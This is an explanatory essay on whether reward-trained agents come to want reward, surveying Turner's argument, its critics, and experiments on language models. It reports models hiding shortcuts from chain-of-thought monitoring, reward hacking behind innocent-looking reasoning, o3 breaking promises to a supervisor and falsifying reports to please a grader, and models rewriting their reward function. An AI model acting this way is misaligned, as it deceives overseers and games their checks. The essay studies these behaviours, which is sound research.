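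If the 26 per cent increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 1,260 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, or about fourfold, although it still mentioned most of the shortcuts it took.

The group update can produce this result even if the model has no plan to conceal anything. Suppose two of four answers pass a test by using a shortcut, which only one of them mentions, and the other two are honest attempts that fail. If a penalty for mentioning the shortcut cancels the reward for passing, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 again. The silent shortcut gets an advantage of 1.73, and the open one gets −0.58, the same as the honest attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to use the shortcut and less likely to mention it.

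Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run at Google without access to the thoughts, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the thoughts caused the fall in mentions. It is less clear that this pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, since ordinary reward can encourage those too. The figures don't show that the model was trying to avoid detection. We can safely conclude that training can steer a model's written reasoning separately from the computation that produces its solutions.

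A model's written reasoning can also differ from what it does when nobody grades the content of that reasoning. In experiments with openly available models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a KL penalty led a model to take shortcuts while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. This may be because the penalty discourages any departure from the earlier model's text. Ordinary-looking reasoning would avoid most of the penalty, and a few unusual lines of code could still earn the reward.

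## Does a rewarded agent come to want reward?

A language model that passes its tests by a shortcut behaves as if it wanted a high score, but it may only have learned habits that used to score well, as a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. AI safety researchers disagree about whether to expect the desire or only the habits. An agent that wanted the reward itself might drop its task and try to control the source of the reward, which researchers call wireheading. A reward obtained this way would be of no use to an agent that cared only about its task.

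### Turner's argument

The best-known case against expecting agents to want reward is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, an AI safety researcher, imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A press of the button acts on the robot by changing its network.
2. The change strengthens whatever led to the press, which becomes more likely to happen again in similar situations.
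3. What led to the press was mostly about rubbish, such as a rule for grabbing rubbish that appears in the middle of the robot's view. It need not have included any thought about the button.
4. The robot can therefore become very good at earning presses without coming to value them.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something an agent would enjoy, with "cognition-updater". Suppose the robot later discovers what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only make it more inclined to press the button again, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it now cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that keeps pressing the button will not clear up anything.

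The robot may have been thinking "clearing up leads to reward" from the start, in which case the presses strengthened that thought too. Turner replies that if the robot works in a blue room, it might just as well have been thinking that clearing up leads to blue walls, and nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls. He accepts that a thought about reward would matter if it occurred. For example, someone who often goes out for pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may gradually come to care more about reward itself.

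Turner's test for an agent that wants reward is whether it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. People might pass this test. Turner concedes that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, though he doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing in the brain.

The four steps show that an agent need not come to want reward. Turner also made the stronger claim that reward probably won't be the main thing such agents want, which depends on which thoughts occur during training. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which include DeepSeek's GRPO.

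### Agents that use reward when they choose

If an agent predicts reward and chooses by its predictions, reward can influence its behaviour through those predictions as well as by changing its network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looks ahead by favouring moves with a high estimated chance of winning. If the robot compares plans in a similar way, and its predictor gives a score of 1 to putting a bottle in the bin and 10 to holding down the button, it will head for the button even if it has never touched it.

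But the scores depend on what the predictor has learned. If its only experience is of rubbish, it might score the button plan 0, because holding down a button is unlike anything that has led to reward before. AlphaGo doesn't try to tamper with the record of who won, since its predictor evaluates only positions on the board. So an agent can choose by predicted reward without treating the reward signal as its goal.

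Some textbook learning methods provably arrive at the policy that earns the most reward, which is another reason to expect agents to pursue it. These methods spread value backwards from a rewarding state to the states that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that is 20 steps away is worth about 12 now, which is more than a reward of 10 available immediately. Turner points out that if this applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. But the proofs assume that the learner explores thoroughly, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

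The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that Turner's reasoning covers only a narrow and largely outdated class of agents that excludes people and today's language models. He says even a model-free method can produce an agent that pursues reward. His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which pays well at any time. A simple network that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after the payoffs swap, until more training corrects it. A network that receives its past rewards as an input can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and can then do so without further changes to its connections.

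A few failures are enough to justify switching levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the network starts with the equivalent of a 1 per cent probability estimate that the levers have swapped. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, so the network should switch after the fourth.

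Gwern is right that an agent's training method doesn't determine how the agent itself chooses. But his example resembles the model by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, whose frozen network also used recent rewards to change its choices without comparing the likely results of each option. An agent can use reward as information without wanting it. Using reward and wanting it are especially hard to tell apart in the lever game, because the only task is to get reward.

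### Does training select for a wish to score well?

Another objection is that training favours agents that score well, and few agents should score better than one that wants a high score. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but people mostly want other things, such as food and friendship, that used to be correlated with having descendants. If the robot earns a press only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training selects equally for wanting presses, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red objects.

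This reply works only if those things always go together. Suppose that in 5 per cent of trials the robot can earn a press only by hiding rubbish under a rug. A tendency to clear up properly succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while a tendency to do whatever earns a press always succeeds. If each tendency gains influence in proportion to its success, the second grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.95 relative to the first each round. Even if it starts with a thousandth of the first's influence, it will have about a sixth as much after 100 rounds and more than 28 times as much after 200.

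This invented calculation assumes that the robot already tends to seek presses, which is what Turner doubted. The assumption is much safer for language models. They are trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reward training begins, so their reasoning can include these things from the start. If such thoughts lead to better scores, reward can strengthen them, just as it strengthened answer-checking in models that already did it occasionally. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of starting with a pretrained language model. He has since withdrawn the argument that thoughts about reward would arrive too late to become an agent's main motive.

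The selection argument still supports other motives as much as it supports wanting reward. In the example, a robot that simply liked hiding rubbish under rugs when it couldn't clear up would score just as well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that can do as well as possible in training, with no special advantage over the others. For instance, a model might care about being the kind that training preserves and treat reward as a means to that.

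### Chisel or selection?

Turner compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into an agent's mind. Other researchers prefer to think of training as selection, in which some tendencies survive and spread. Both descriptions can apply to the same update. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) treats the rule for grabbing rubbish as a "cognitive pattern", a computation that influences what an AI does and gains or loses influence through selection.

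The chisel metaphor shows that the order of events matters. Where one cut falls affects where the next can go, and similarly, a robot that already cares about rubbish may never come to care about the button. But the person with the button has less control than a sculptor. They choose only when to press, and the agent's own thoughts at that moment largely determine what the press strengthens.

The comparison with natural selection is a better guide to where long training leads, since a small advantage can add up over many rounds. It also shows that success doesn't require wanting it, because a plant can spread without wishing to. But natural selection acts on whole organisms, whereas an update can alter parts of many patterns at once and leave a mixture. Thinking in terms of selection can also lead people to assume that the best possible pattern will win, even if it has never occurred. Turner's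 argument is strongest for early training and his critics' for later training, which may explain why each side finds its own comparison so natural.

### Reward as evidence of value

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that reward signals in people and animals are evidence. On this view, they inform the agent, whereas a chisel or a process of selection acts on it without informing it. He starts from a conflict between two jobs that theorists give to reward. Reward has to be simple enough for innate circuits to produce, like the response to sugar, if it is to teach. But it is also supposed to be what the agent ultimately aims for, and people who love science or their children don't seem to be aiming for bursts of an innate signal.

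De Font-Reaulx argues that the mind tries to estimate a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence of it. Similarly, light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, but the resulting perception is of the object, not the retina. Evidence other than reward can also change the estimate. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having taken a bite.

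On this view, wireheading is a mistake. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that clearing up is valuable and that it isn't. If a button press follows clearing up 90 per cent of the time when clearing up is valuable and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't, one press raises the probability that it is valuable to 75 per cent. If the robot then presses the button itself, it gets a signal whether or not clearing up is valuable, so the signal is no evidence either way and the probability stays at 75 per cent.

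De Font-Reaulx agrees with Turner that the reward signal is not the target, but disagrees with Turner's claim that reward doesn't express how good things are. His theory allows for ordinary learning by prediction error. Under standard assumptions, the learned values will approach the true ones if the signal equals basic value on average. They won't if the signal is systematically misleading, such as when it responds to sugar but healthy eating is what matters.

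De Font-Reaulx infers that a rational agent would not wirehead if it could discount signals it knows to be misleading. Designers would first have to build such an agent, and ordinary reward training does not guarantee one. A basic prediction-error learner updates on a signal it produced itself just as it does on any other. People often can't fully discount misleading signals either. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people kept looking at a colour that used to signal a more valuable prize, even after they had learned that the prizes were now worth the same.

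### Gaming a reward and wanting it

When language models began to cheat on coding tests, many readers concluded that Turner had been wrong. He replied that they had confused cheating on a test with wanting reward for its own sake. A model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but a model that wanted reward for its own sake would also be willing to alter the score directly. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. In the last task, the model could rewrite its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1 per cent of trials.

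Turner also warns against taking a model's written reasoning at face value. "To get a higher reward, I should do this" might express a desire for reward, but it might also be a loose way of referring to success, an imitation of how AI systems reason in stories, or a step towards some other goal. He now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a trained agent will pursue reward, partly because the text used to train language models so often describes clever AI systems doing so.

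His distinction is sound, but it makes his view hard to test by watching how models behave. A model that wants to do the task and a model that wants to please its grader will act the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took two copies of a model and trained each to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that favours single quotation marks in computer code and a company leadership that favours double ones. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies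 ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

gap = rate of single quotation marks when the grader favours them − rate when the grader favours double ones

If the rates are 70 and 30 per cent, the gap is +40 points, and the model sides with the grader. A negative gap means that it sides with the leadership. (For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.)

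Simply telling a model what its grader wants would not have worked as well, because the model might not believe it or might recognise a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The opposing preferences also matter, because in early trials with only one source of preferences, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership wanted it too.

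To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps pointed to the intended target in nearly every case. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

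They then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from before any safety training. For each stage, they made 36 copies with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later stages sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed little between stages, so the increase wasn't just due to later stages absorbing documents better. The increase was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer ones.

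Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to complete its work. In each case, the documents described leaders who wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
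|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the model broke a promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

This comes close to the test for an explicit goal in which an action stops producing its outcome. The copies had not earned or lost any reward for keeping promises since learning what the grader approved of, so habit alone would not explain the difference. At the late stage, the model seems to have chosen its actions with the grader's approval as a goal. But nobody made the approval itself worthless, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model wanted it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Turner's stricter test requires a model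 to choose reward over its task, and a model that breaks a promise in order to finish the task has not done that.

The results come from one training run and mostly from coding, and the released version of o3 had further training. The model often failed to recall the documents in some settings. The documents could also have favoured the grader in a way the researchers overlooked, although this would not easily explain why the effect grew during training.

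Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Training a model to game a reward seems to bring it closer to wanting the reward, though the two may be different things, as Turner holds.

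*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and found no such increase. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reward training, or the wrong kind, to show the effect. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers always makes a model seek reward.

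### Why varied training may matter

Turner suggested in 2022 that training on varied tasks might lead an agent to want reward. An agent that learns only to solve mazes can rely on habits that suit mazes. If it also has to write sonnets, each habit helps with only part of its training, while thinking about reward might help with all of it.

A simplified calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 rewards, 20 after thinking about what the grader wants and 980 by using a habit specific to the task. If there is only one kind of task, a single habit receives all 980. If there are 100 kinds, each habit receives only about 10, and the thought about the grader, with 20, becomes the most rewarded pattern. It would overtake the habits at about 50 kinds of task, or at about 500 if it were ten times rarer at the start.

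*Physics of RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more developed toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking thoughts dominate, however rare they are at first, and the variety required plotted against their initial frequency is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a general framework for such questions. The framework breaks down changes in a trait's frequency into the training pressures that cause them, and the researchers checked it against real training runs. They argue that such measurements could help test the mostly qualitative arguments about why some traits spread during training.

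Training on many kinds of task should favour trying to do what the user asked as well as seeking reward, because both strategies work across tasks. The relative advantage of seeking reward depends on how often the grader rewards something the user would not want. Developers could therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking by fixing faulty graders, without making training less varied. The researchers did not change the variety of training in the o3 experiments, so those experiments can't confirm that variety explains the increase.

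### What is left of the dispute

Turner's critics can accept his account of how training begins. The person with the button can train the robot to be an excellent cleaner before it knows the button exists, and each press strengthens only what was already happening in its network. Turner can also accept that training may go further, and for language models he largely has. Once an agent can think about reward, reward can strengthen that thought until it guides the agent's choices, much as tasting cake can lead someone to plan to buy more.

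They still disagree about how strong such a goal will become. Turner has said he would change his mind if a model met two conditions after ordinary reward training, without being told to maximise reward. First, when it could have either a higher score or a finished task but not both, it would have to choose the score more than 70 per cent of the time, across many kinds of task. Second, it would have to try to influence the score itself, for example by altering the program that calculates it. The late version of o3 gave up honesty to gain a grader's approval, but Højmark and colleagues did not give it the option of gaining approval without doing the task.
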